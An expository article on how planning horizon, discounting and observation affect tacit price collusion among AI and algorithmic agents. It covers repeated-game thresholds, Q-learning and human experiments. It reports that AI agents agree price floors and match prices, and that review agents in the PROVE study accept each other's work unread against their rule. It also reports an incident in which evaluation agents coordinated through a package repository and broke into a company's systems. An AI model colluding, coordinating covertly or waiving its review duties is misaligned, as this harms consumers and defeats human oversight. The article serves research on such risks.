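# Planning horizon, discounting and observation as controls on collusion among AI agents

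## Tacit collusion, planning horizon and observation: the terms

Collusion is cooperation among parties who ought to be competing, at the expense of someone outside the group. In the textbook case, a set of firms keep their prices high together, so their customers pay more. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) recounts that US law has banned deals to do this for well over a century. Such a ban is hard to apply when the sellers are computer programs that never made a deal. Two programs that meet in the same market day after day can still collude tacitly, with each holding back from competing because it expects retaliation if it competes harder.

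In repeated-game theory, the mathematics of players who interact repeatedly, tacit collusion depends on two conditions. The players must care enough about the future for later punishment to deter them, and they must be able to find out what the others did. A designer could try to remove either condition, by building agents that plan only a short way ahead or by hiding their rivals' moves from them.

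Current AI agents fall into this behaviour easily. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game between three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private back-channel had explicitly agreed price floors by round 3; one remarked in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel of communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. The agreed price floors are plainly collusion, but the matched prices are harder to classify, since identical sellers competing hard would also end up at identical prices. Anthropic counts the matching as collusion, but does not report how high the matched prices were or how the agents responded to a rival that undercut them.

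### A single round of pricing

Most research on the question uses markets, for a practical reason: in a simple enough market one can calculate exactly what competition would produce and what perfect collusion would produce. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set up the market that later studies keep returning to, and Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, kept its numbers when they tested language-model agents. Two sellers choose their prices at the same moment. Seller 1 then sells

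q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

and the same formula with the prices swapped gives seller 2's sales. Economists call this logit demand: a seller's share of the customers falls smoothly as its price rises, with no sudden jump when it becomes the dearer of the two. The 2 is the quality of each product. The 0.25, written μ, measures how different the two products are in customers' eyes; as μ shrinks towards 0 they become perfect substitutes. The 1 at the end stands for buying from neither seller, an outside option with a value of 0. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so seller 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁ in the round.

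| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 |
| 1.92 | 1.47 | 0.118 | 0.368 |

The competitive price, about 1.47, is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, so neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price. It is well above cost because the products differ a little and a small price rise does not drive every customer away. The monopoly price, about 1.92, maximises the sellers' combined profit. Each seller earns half as much again as at the competitive price, and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6% to 27%.

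In a single round, neither seller has a reason to keep its price at 1.92. If seller 2 charges 1.92, seller 1 does best by charging 1.66, which earns it 0.412. The best reply to 1.66 is about 1.55, the best reply to that is about 1.51, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches 1.47. A seller that then raises its price to 1.92 while its rival stays at 1.47 earns 0.118, roughly half of what it earned before.

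Researchers often report where agents' average profit falls between these benchmarks as a profit gain, which is average profit minus competitive profit, divided by the difference between monopoly and competitive profit. The profit gain is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. In this market, an average profit of 0.30 is a profit gain of about 0.67.

### Repetition and punishment

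When the sellers compete repeatedly, each can make its future prices depend on what its rival charges now. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives a simple example, which game theorists call grim trigger. A seller charges the high price as long as everyone always has, and switches permanently to the competitive price once anyone has not. Against a rival that follows this rule, a seller that undercuts the monopoly price earns about 0.07 extra once but loses about 0.11 in every later round.

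Whether that is a bad bargain depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight from 0 to 1 that an agent gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff t periods away counts δ^t as much as one today. The critical discount factor is the lowest δ at which sticking to the collusive price pays better than undercutting it. The weights from the current period onwards add up to 1/(1 − δ), the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of periods that still count. It is 20 periods at δ = 0.95, the value Calvano and colleagues used, 10 at 0.9 and only 2 at 0.5. A short-sighted agent has δ = 0 and considers only the current period. The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, because profits beyond it still count. At δ = 0.95, a profit 20 periods away is worth 36% of the same profit today.

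Harrington defines collusion by its scheme of reward and punishment, and treats high prices as the result. A government price floor also raises prices above the competitive level, but without collusion. Harrington compares collusion to a contract that must enforce itself because no court will. The penalty must be severe enough to deter firms from deviating, and the firms must find it in their own interest to carry it out when one of them does.

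Learning agents can reach high prices without any such scheme, because they may learn badly and never discover that a price cut would pay. High prices with no threat behind them are seeming collusion, and they can look the same as real collusion on a price chart. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tell the two apart by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the two versions. If both sellers charge 1.81 and the forced cut goes to 1.63, a rival that matches in full charges 1.63 next period in the copy and 1.81 in the original. A response alone is weak evidence of enforcement. Tran and Yu calculate that even a seller interested only in current profit follows a rival's cut by 0.29 to 0.44 of its size, because that is its best reply to a cheaper competitor. To count as enforcement,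 the response must be stronger than this and leave the cheat worse off.

Keppo and colleagues doubt that the distinction is worth making. They argue that elevated prices harm consumers whatever process produced them, and that outcomes are the only thing one can currently measure in systems as opaque as language models. That seems reasonable for estimating harm, but choosing a remedy requires knowing what keeps prices high. A shorter horizon works by making threats of later punishment ineffective, so it does not help where no such threat was holding prices up.

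### What an agent sees and what it remembers

A seller can punish a rival's price cut only if it learns of the cut and still has a record of it when it next sets a price. Monitoring is what an agent can observe of its rivals' past actions, and how accurately and how soon it can observe them. Memory is the number of past periods on which the agent can condition its next action. Calvano and colleagues gave their programs perfect monitoring and a memory of one period, so each program saw both sellers' exact prices from the previous period and nothing earlier. With a memory of zero, the programs could not have punished a price cut even with perfect monitoring.

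Keppo and colleagues treat monitoring in their theory as the probability that a seller detects its rival's price cut, and in their experiments as access to the rival's price history. Even without that history, a seller that understood the market could infer a cut from its own sales, because demand has no random element. In the standard market, a seller charging 1.92 sells 0.36 if its rival charges the same and 0.22 if the rival has cut its price to 1.66.

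A language-model agent's memory is mostly text placed in its prompt. Keppo and colleagues supply up to 100 past rounds; Tran and Yu's prompted agents see the last 30 periods and a note they wrote to themselves. A note can preserve information about an event long after the prompt stops showing that period, so the number of periods shown may understate how much the agent retains. In Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026), the agents check each other's work instead of setting prices. Cahyono splits their record into past chat, private reflections and the reasons given with each decision, and deletes each part separately.

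### Q-learning

Much of the evidence comes from Q-learning, a trial-and-error method simple enough that each of its few settings has a clear economic meaning. The agent keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in and a column for every action. The entry Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the total discounted profit from taking action a in situation s and choosing as well as it can from then on. In Calvano and colleagues' market an agent has 15 prices to choose from and the situation is the pair of prices from the last round, which makes 225 rows and 3,375 entries. After each round the agent revises one entry:

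new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ π + δ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here π is the profit the agent has just earned and s′ is the situation it is now in. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry in the row for s′, which is the agent's estimate of the best it can do from there, and δ discounts that estimate by one period. The bracket is therefore a new estimate of the action's value. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards it.

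Suppose both sellers charged 1.92 last round and the agent's entry for undercutting to 1.66 is 6.75, the value of earning monopoly profit for ever at δ = 0.95. The agent undercuts and earns 0.412. Because of past retaliation, it values the resulting situation at only 4.46, the value of earning competitive profit for ever. The bracket is then 0.412 + 0.95 × 4.46 = 4.65, and with α = 0.15 the entry drops from 6.75 to 6.43. After a few more attempts, the agent rates undercutting clearly below keeping the price at 1.92. With δ = 0, the bracket would contain only the current profit, 0.412 for undercutting against 0.337 for keeping the price, so retaliation could not change the comparison.

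The agent must sometimes pick a price at random to fill in the table, and Calvano and colleagues make these random choices less likely as learning goes on. Because the rival is learning at the same time, the best action keeps changing, and no general theorem guarantees that two such agents will settle on stable strategies. In practice, nearly all the agents in their study did, at prices well above the competitive level.

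### Five meanings of "horizon"

People use "horizon" for the δ in the Q-learning equation, which is a number in a program, and for several other things. A finding about one of them may not apply to the others.

If everyone knows which round of a game is the last, everyone cheats in that round because nobody can punish them afterwards. That removes the reason to behave in the round before, and *Refundable Deposits* (2026) follows this argument back to the first round. If play ends at random instead, another round may follow any given one, so experimenters use random endings to imitate endless play. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), for instance, each game continues after every round with a fixed probability, and a control game has a known length equal to the expected length of the random game.

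The probability that a game continues affects the weight on future payoffs in the same way as patience does, and theorists often use one symbol for both, as *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) does in its baseline model. *Evolutionary games on graphs* separates the two in the formula δ = (1 − p)/(1 + r), where p is the chance that the game ends after a given period and r is the interest rate per period. A 2% chance of ending and 3% interest give a δ of about 0.95, as does a 5% chance of ending with no interest. The δ in an agent's learning rule need not match the value calculated from p and r. For example, a Q-learning agent with δ = 0 gives no weight to future rewards, even in a market that never closes.

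When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they strengthen the actions that led to reward. The model has no table of values to discount, but developers still have to decide which later rewards to credit to each action. The range of rewards they choose is the credit window. Tran and Yu credit each price with the profit of its own period plus the profits of later periods, discounted by δ. The credit reflects the rival's later responses only if δ is above 0, and without them a model cannot learn to avoid punishment or to inflict it. Training episodes last 16 periods, so the window cannot extend beyond that. The window affects what the model learns but has no role after training.

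An operator can also write the horizon into the prompt. Keppo and colleagues tell each agent to maximise discounted profit and state the discount factor, which is 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. As they acknowledge, how the model processes that instruction internally is unknown, and whether it prices accordingly is an empirical question. An agent told to be short-sighted is still playing a game that continues after the current round, and it may have learned a lot about price wars in training.

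### Collusion outside markets

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They point out that several leading proposals for keeping advanced AI safe depend on systems not cooperating, including schemes in which AI systems help people oversee other AI systems. If the overseeing system cooperates with the one it oversees, the scheme fails, perhaps without anyone noticing.

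In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, which should have had no contact with each other, began leaving messages for one another in a package repository. Together they broke into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, cite this incident but study a much less dangerous setting. Two agents work through ten episodes, and in each one they do a task and then accept or reject the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept work only after reading its complete log. The log is thousands of characters long and messages can hold only about a thousand, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. It is then told whether the work was correct. The work was correct in 87% of episodes, so an obedient agent is repeatedly told that the work it rejected was correct. After a few episodes, the agents start accepting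 each other's work without reading the log. Luo and colleagues report that this happened in 93.6% of runs across ten models in an earlier study by Shi and colleagues.

That is collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense but not in Harrington's, because neither agent punishes the other for rejecting. Each correct verdict earns 10 points, so accepting unread work immediately earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it earns 1.3. An agent with δ = 0 would have the same reason to accept. The long interaction matters because feedback accumulates in the agents' memory. Shortening the planning horizon would therefore have little effect here, but limiting memory might have more.

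## How much patience collusion needs

Suppose that seller 2 follows grim trigger in the standard market and that both sellers have charged the monopoly price so far. Seller 1 can keep to that price, or it can undercut once and face the competitive price from then on. Let C be its profit per period while collusion lasts, D its profit in the period when it undercuts, and N its competitive profit. Keeping to the price is worth

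C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that keeping to the price is at least as good when C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, or

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. Its numerator is the gain from cheating, and its denominator is the drop in profit when the punishment begins. In the standard market, C is 0.3375, D is 0.4117 (from a price of 1.66) and N is 0.2229, so the critical discount factor is 0.0742/0.1888, or 0.39. Calvano and colleagues also estimate it at about 40%.

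A δ of 0.39 represents very little patience, with an effective horizon of 1.6 periods. If a firm discounted the future only because of interest, the interest rate would have to be about 154% between one price change and the next before undercutting became profitable.

An operator might limit an agent with a fixed planning window instead of a discount factor. An agent with a two-period window adds up its profits for this period and the next, with equal weight, and ignores everything later. If it undercuts now, it expects 0.412 + 0.223 = 0.635. If it keeps to the monopoly price in both periods, it expects 0.675. If it plans to keep to that price now and undercut next period, it expects 0.749, so it chooses this plan. But the window moves forward each period, so the agent then faces the same comparison and postpones the undercut again. A rolling window of two periods is therefore enough to sustain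 the monopoly price, and only a window of one period makes the agent undercut.

### Milder and harsher punishments

Grim trigger never forgives, which makes it a poor description of most real price wars. If the sellers return to the monopoly price after T periods of competition, cheating still gains 0.074 once, but it now costs 0.115 in only T later periods. Collusion then requires

D − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δ^T)(C − N).

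The critical discount factor is about 0.65 for one period of punishment, 0.45 for two and 0.41 for three. Further periods make almost no difference, because an agent with a discount factor of 0.4 weights the fourth period ahead at less than 3%.

Punishments can also be harsher than grim trigger. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, point out that a price war may push profits below the competitive level for a while, and that tougher punishments can support higher prices. Suppose that after any cheating both sellers charge 1.00, which is their cost, for one period and then return to 1.92, and that they repeat the punishment if either fails to take part. A cheat now loses a whole period of monopoly profit, so a δ of 0.22 is enough to deter it. Sellers must also find the punishment worth carrying out. A seller that avoided it by charging 1.32 would earn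 0.069 immediately but delay the return to monopoly profit by one period, which would leave it worse off for any δ above 0.20. The threshold of 0.39 therefore applies only to grim trigger, and an operator who set δ at 0.3 would rule out grim trigger at the monopoly price but not this harsher strategy.

The threats in the harsher schemes may not be credible. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, observe that a punishment that also hurts the punisher is hard to believe, because after one player cheats, both would gain by forgetting it and starting again. If both expect this, the threat doesn't deter cheating, which in many games strictly limits the cooperation that players can sustain. The objection also applies to grim trigger, since permanent competition hurts the punisher as much as it hurts the cheat.

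### Higher prices and more sellers

The monopoly price is the most demanding target. Keppo and colleagues prove, for a market with linear demand, that the critical discount factor rises with the price the sellers are trying to hold. The same is true in the standard market:

| Price both sellers hold | Profit each | Best undercut | Profit from undercutting | Profit gain | Critical δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
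| 1.60 | 0.272 | 1.53 | 0.278 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 1.57 | 0.321 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 1.80 | 0.327 | 1.61 | 0.364 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| 1.92 | 0.337 | 1.66 | 0.412 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

Two sellers with a δ of 0.26 cannot hold the monopoly price by grim trigger, but they can hold 1.80 and earn about 90% of the extra profit. The minimum δ falls towards 0 as the price they try to hold approaches the competitive one, because each seller is then close to its best reply and has almost nothing to gain by cheating. Shortening the horizon in this market therefore gradually lowers the highest price they can sustain, and that price reaches the competitive level of 1.47 only when δ is exactly 0.

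Textbook thresholds usually come from markets for identical goods, which behave differently. When n sellers offer the same product at the same cost, customers all buy from the cheapest. Competition drives profit to zero, each colluding seller earns 1/n of the monopoly profit, and a seller that undercuts the others by a penny takes all of it. Putting these values into the formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. The sellers therefore need an effective horizon of n periods. In an example from Ivaldi and colleagues, two firms with a δ of about 0.6 could maintain the monopoly price, but three would have to sell at cost. They add that this all-or-nothing pattern is special to the simple case, and that sellers can generally sustain higher prices as δ rises.

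Collusion needs less patience when products differ, because a seller that undercuts its rivals wins only some of their customers. If a third seller joins the standard market on the same terms, the minimum discount factor for collusion is about 0.49, compared with 0.67 for identical goods. With a fourth seller, it is about 0.56, compared with 0.75.

Market conditions also change how much patience collusion needs. Ivaldi and colleagues show that growth at a rate g per period has the same effect as multiplying δ by (1 + g), because the profits that punishment would take away keep growing. Fluctuating demand makes collusion harder. During a boom, the gain from cheating is unusually large while the punishment will cost only an average amount, so two sellers of identical goods whose demand swings at random by 50% either way need a δ of 0.6 instead of 0.5. The prospect of entry also raises the threshold,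 because newcomers would compete away future profits whether or not anyone had cheated. An operator who fixed an agent's δ just below the threshold in a flat market could find it too high to prevent collusion once the market began to grow.

### Periods are price changes

All of these horizons are measured in interactions rather than clock time, because an agent that cheats keeps its gain until its rival can next change its price, however long that takes. An agent that looks a week ahead has 168 periods in view if it reprices hourly but only one if it reprices weekly, in which case it behaves as if it were short-sighted.

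Ivaldi and colleagues calculate the threshold for two sellers of identical goods who fix their prices for T periods at a time. A seller that cheats keeps its gain for T periods before the other can respond, so the threshold rises from 1/2 to (1/2)^(1/T). In the standard market it becomes 0.39^(1/T). If δ is an agent's daily discount factor, the threshold for the monopoly price is 0.39 with daily repricing, 0.88 with weekly repricing and 0.97 with monthly repricing. An agent with a daily δ of 0.9 could therefore sustain the monopoly price under weekly but not monthly repricing.

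This makes slower repricing an alternative to a shorter horizon, and a marketplace could impose it without access to the agents. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a version of this in public purchasing, where the US government has bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among suppliers. Large, rare auctions increase what a bidder can win by undercutting today and delay its rivals' next chance to retaliate. Slow detection of a price cut has a similar effect to slow repricing.

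Software agents usually act so often that discounting does little to discourage collusion. Even if a firm discounts heavily over a year, the discount between two price changes a few minutes apart is negligible. The effect on collusion of limiting the planning horizon to days or weeks therefore depends on how often the agents act.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

The threshold is an instance of a general result called the folk theorem. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved the version closest to the calculation above. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the single round does. They sustain it in an equilibrium of the repeated game by threatening to return to that single-round equilibrium for good if anyone deviates.

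Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the range of sustainable outcomes. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest level to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In a two-player game, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of payoffs above that level. If either deviates, both play strategies that hold the other to at most the minimax payoff for a fixed number of periods, and the punishment restarts if either refuses to take part. The threat is credible because carrying it out is always in the players' interest. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition, which ensures that the group can reward those who carried out a punishment.

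The theorem allows some outcomes that are worse for the sellers than competition. If no seller in the standard market may price below cost, one seller can hold the other's profit down to about 0.069. Patient sellers could then be in equilibrium at any common profit from just above 0.069 up to the monopoly level of 0.337, and charging 1.47 in every period remains an equilibrium at every δ. Patience therefore makes collusion possible but not certain. Ivaldi and colleagues likewise say that their theory identifies an industry's possible equilibria but does not predict which one will emerge.

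A more recent theorem about AI agents also leaves open whether they will collude. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, considers agents that infer their opponents' strategies from past play and learn to respond almost optimally. Under certain conditions, chiefly that their initial beliefs do not rule out what the opponents do, such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, which may be collusive or competitive. Agents that predict only their opponents' next move and respond to it converge to an equilibrium of the single round, which in the standard market is the competitive price.

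### Trusting the rival to collude

To predict which equilibrium will arise, economists usually ask how risky it is to try colluding when the rival might not. The calculation is simplest if each seller considers only two plans, grim trigger at 1.92 or charging 1.47 in every period. Two ratios then describe the market, each a difference in profit divided by the gain from successful collusion, C − N. The temptation g, about 0.27 here, is the extra profit from charging 1.47 instead of 1.92 against a rival at 1.92. The loss ℓ, about 0.92, is the profit lost by charging 1.92 instead of 1.47 against a rival at 1.47.

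With only these two prices available, collusion is an equilibrium when δ is at least g/(1 + g), or 0.21. This threshold is lower than 0.39 because a seller that cheats must drop its price to 1.47, even though it would earn more at 1.66. The formula Keppo and colleagues derive assumes the same restriction, so it understates the patience needed when sellers can choose any price.

Now suppose that a seller thinks its rival equally likely to follow either plan. If grim trigger is still its better choice, collusion is risk dominant. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give the condition as

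δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ),

which comes to 0.54 in this market, or about 0.58 if the doubtful seller may open at any price it likes. The loss ℓ does not appear in the equilibrium condition, because there the seller takes its rival's cooperation for granted.

A finer measure asks how confident a seller must be that its rival will collude before it is worth trying. The range of beliefs below that level is the basin of attraction of always defecting, and its size is

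(1 − δ)ℓ / [δ + (1 − δ)(ℓ − g)].

In the two-price market, a seller with a δ of 0.3 must be about 85% sure that its rival will collude before trying to collude is worthwhile. At a δ of 0.5 it must be 56% sure, and at 0.95 only 5%. Most experimenters give their agents enough patience that trying to collude is worthwhile even against a rival that will probably compete.

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived a criterion of this kind from axioms. The criterion has a strictly higher critical discount factor than the standard one, and it predicted behaviour well in their experiment. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners’ other Dilemma*, reached the same threshold by comparing a cooperative equilibrium with the safe one in which everybody defects.

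The best evidence comes from experiments with people. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers in which 2,415 subjects played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. By their seventh game, 14% of subjects cooperated in the opening round in treatments where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49% did where it could. When the treatments were divided by risk dominance instead, 16% cooperated where cooperation was not risk dominant and 56% where it was. Neither condition guarantees cooperation. In one treatment with a δ of 0.75, a g of 1 and an ℓ of 8, very few subjects cooperated. Cooperation could be an equilibrium there because δ was above 0.5, but it would have been risk dominant only with a δ of at least 0.9.

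The effect of patience also grew with experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate from the pooled data that raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 would increase first-round cooperation by 13 percentage points in a subject's first game and 61 points in the fifteenth. A brief trial could therefore miss most of the effect of a change in horizon, at least with human players.

Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, extended the basin measure to larger groups. In their game, a player with one partner needed to be 33% sure that the partner would cooperate. With three partners who all had to cooperate, and whose choices the player treated as independent, it needed to be 69% sure of each. Sustained cooperation followed this measure, and they reproduced the pattern with pricing algorithms. The measure no longer predicted cooperation when subjects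 could send each other messages before play. In one game, messages raised sustained cooperation from below 1% to 80%. Messages had no effect when the researchers lowered δ until collusion was barely an equilibrium, so communication can make up for a lack of confidence in the other players but not for a lack of patience.

The assumption that sellers choose independently is questionable for some AI agents. If several sellers run copies of one model, each copy's choice is evidence about the others' choices. If the choices are perfectly correlated, Boczoń and colleagues' formula gives the same required belief for any number of sellers. Their human subjects behaved much more as if the choices were independent.

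### Unequal patience

An operator usually controls only its own agent, so the agents in a market may differ in patience. Keppo and colleagues show that when sellers share the market equally, each must pass the threshold separately, so the least patient seller limits what the group can sustain. If one seller in the standard market has a δ of 0.95 and the other 0.2, the highest price that grim trigger can sustain is about 1.73. The pair still achieves a profit gain of 0.78, even though the impatient seller has an effective horizon of only 1.25 periods. If the second seller has a δ of 0, no threat can keep its price above its best reply. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, pairing a patient language-model agent with a short-sighted one lowered prices, but not to the competitive level.

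Dividing the market unequally can loosen the least patient seller's constraint. With identical goods, a seller with a share s of the collusive profit needs a δ of at least 1 − s, because a larger share leaves it less to gain by taking the rest. If two sellers have discount factors of 0.3 and 0.8, an equal split fails because the first needs 0.5. A split of 70% to 30% works because the first then needs only 0.3 and the second 0.7. Adding the two sellers' conditions shows that some split will work whenever their average discount factor is at least 0.5. Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, prove more generally that collusion is possible if and only if the average discount factor exceeds a threshold.

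The split may also change over time. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, finds a path on which the less patient firms start with the largest share of the market and gradually cede it to the more patient ones. Such arrangements are hard to reach for sellers who cannot discuss them, because each has to recognise an uneven split as cooperation and not as an attack by its rival. They also cannot sustain collusion with a seller whose δ is 0, because that seller would have to receive the entire market, leaving its rival no reason to collude.

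## When the agents know the game will end

An operator can also limit how far ahead agents look by fixing the last round and announcing it. In theory, this is a much stronger control than a low discount factor. Two sellers in the standard market with a δ of 0.95 have an effective horizon of 20 periods and can easily hold the monopoly price. But if they know the market closes after 20 rounds, theory predicts that they will charge the competitive price from the first round, however patient they are.

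The argument is called backward induction because it starts from the end. In round 20, no later punishment is possible and the single round has one equilibrium, so both sellers charge 1.47 whatever happened earlier. In round 19, each seller knows it will earn 0.223 in round 20 whatever it does now. Cutting its price can't reduce its later profit, so both charge 1.47 again. The same reasoning applies to round 18, and so on back to round 1. Each seller earns 4.46 over the 20 rounds instead of 6.75. In a market of 20,000 rounds, the same argument would lead both sellers to charge 1.47 in every round.

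In a pricing market, this argument assumes that sellers ignore threats their rival would not want to carry out. It doesn't need that assumption in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is the only Nash outcome of the repeated game, as *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains. In a pricing market, however, a seller can punish its rival by pushing the rival's profit below the competitive level. For example, seller 2 could threaten to charge 1.00 in round 20 if seller 1 undercuts in round 19. That would cost seller 1 about 0.15, twice what it gained by undercutting. But seller 2 would earn nothing in that round, so seller 1 has no reason to believe the threat. A program could make the same threat credible if the response were fixed in its code and its rival knew this.

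### Why collusion can survive a known end

Backward induction also needs the last round to have only one equilibrium. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, showed that players can sustain cooperation in earlier rounds when the last round has several. Suppose the standard market had a second equilibrium in which each seller earned only 0.12. The sellers could charge 1.92 through round 19 and compete only in round 20, playing the better equilibrium if nobody had cheated and the worse one if somebody had. A seller that undercut in round 19 would gain 0.074 in that round and lose 0.103 in the next. The threat is credible because neither seller could gain by departing from the worse equilibrium alone.

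Doubt about the rival can have a similar effect. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982) supposed that a player sees a small chance that the other is a simple cooperative type. In the standard market, seller 1 might suspect that seller 2 is a program that follows grim trigger to the end. Against such a program, seller 1 does best by colluding for 19 rounds and undercutting in the 20th. This earns it 6.82, which is 2.22 more than the 4.60 it would earn by charging 1.47 throughout. At worst, seller 2 competes from the start, and seller 1 loses 0.105 by opening at 1.92. Opening high is worthwhile if the chance of facing the program is at least 0.105/(2.22 + 0.105), or 4.5%. With only two rounds, the chance would have to be at least 40%.

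A seller 2 that is not such a program now has a reason to imitate one. If it undercuts early, it reveals that it is not one, and competition begins. If it keeps charging 1.92, seller 1 remains unsure and both keep earning monopoly profit. Towards the end there is little profit left to protect, so the collusion breaks down. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game, so lengthening the game mostly adds cooperative rounds.

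Radner (1980) assumed instead that sellers settle for close to the highest possible profit. Against grim trigger, a perfectly timed final undercut raises a seller's total profit over 20 rounds by 1.1%, from 6.75 to 6.82. A seller that ignores gains of this size will collude throughout. But if it recalculates in round 20, the same undercut raises its remaining profit by 22%, so a seller that keeps recalculating is likely to cheat late in the game.

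Collusion can also survive because the players' strategies are too simple to count the rounds, as Neyman (1985) showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*. Each player in this model chooses a machine with a limited number of internal states to play the whole game. A machine that colludes for 19 rounds and cheats in the 20th needs 20 states to keep count, while grim trigger needs only two. If the machines have fewer states than the game has rounds, neither can time the final cheat, so backward induction cannot start. The Q-learning agents of Calvano and colleagues are similarly limited because they see only the last round's prices and cannot tell one round from another while prices stay constant.

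### Looking only a few moves ahead

Limited foresight is the most awkward exception for an operator, because it suggests that making an agent look less far ahead could make collusion more likely. Jehiel (1998), in *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria*, describes players who forecast only the next n moves and choose the action with the best discounted average payoff over them. In equilibrium, these forecasts are correct after every possible history. A player is short-sighted when n is zero and fully rational when n is infinite. Jehiel also shows that players can learn to forecast correctly during the game if they make occasional mistakes that become vanishingly rare.

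*Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) applies the idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Limited foresight sometimes leads to cooperation in every round, but never to defection in every round. In the model, the players' assessment of their payoffs varies at random with their state of mind. *Repeated Games and Limited Forecasting* (Jehiel, 1998) uses similar randomness to represent a player's vague view of what lies beyond its horizon.

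The standard market, restricted to the prices 1.92 and 1.47, shows how such vagueness can favour collusion. For a seller that looks at the current round and the next two, colluding beats undercutting by 0.199 over the three rounds if its rival follows grim trigger. If the rival will compete whatever happens, charging 1.47 beats charging 1.92 by only 0.105. Suppose the seller's vague view of later rounds can shift either comparison by up to 0.15 in either direction. The seller still colludes reliably in the first case, but in the second it sometimes charges 1.92, so a forecast of constant competition would be wrong. Greater patience gives the vague part more weight, which fits Jehiel's finding that cooperation may be easier to sustain when players are not too patient.

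These games have no last round, however. When the agents know when the game will end, collusion can unravel even if they look only one round ahead. A seller in round 18 will compete if it correctly forecasts that round 19 will be competitive, a seller in round 17 will compete if it correctly forecasts the same of round 18, and so on back to the first round. Collusion survives if the agents forecast wrongly, for instance by expecting the current pattern to continue until the deadline is within their horizon. *Three steps ahead* studies a related case in which players choose how long before the end they will learn the length of the game. If players sometimes, but not always, observe each other's foresight, a stable population can contain some who look one step ahead and others who look three, and they cooperate early in the game.

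*Inequity aversion and limited foresight in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* reanalyses 12 experiments and finds evidence that people have limited foresight too. But showing that a short planning window would make AI agents collude more would require a direct test.

### How people play when they know the last round

The cleanest comparison of known and random endings comes from Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*. In this experiment, 390 students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Some knew that each game would last exactly four rounds, while for others a die gave a 3/4 chance of another round after each one. Both kinds of game had an expected length of four rounds, so any difference had to come from what players knew about the ending. Once the students had some practice, they cooperated at these rates:

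| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four known rounds | 34.6% | 21.6% | 19.0% | 10.6% |
| 3/4 chance of another round | 46.2% | 40.8% | 38.8% | 34.6% |

Knowing when the game would end reduced students' cooperation from the start, and in the last round they cooperated about as often as in single-round games (10.3%). But a third of the students still cooperated in the first round, although backward induction predicts that nobody would.

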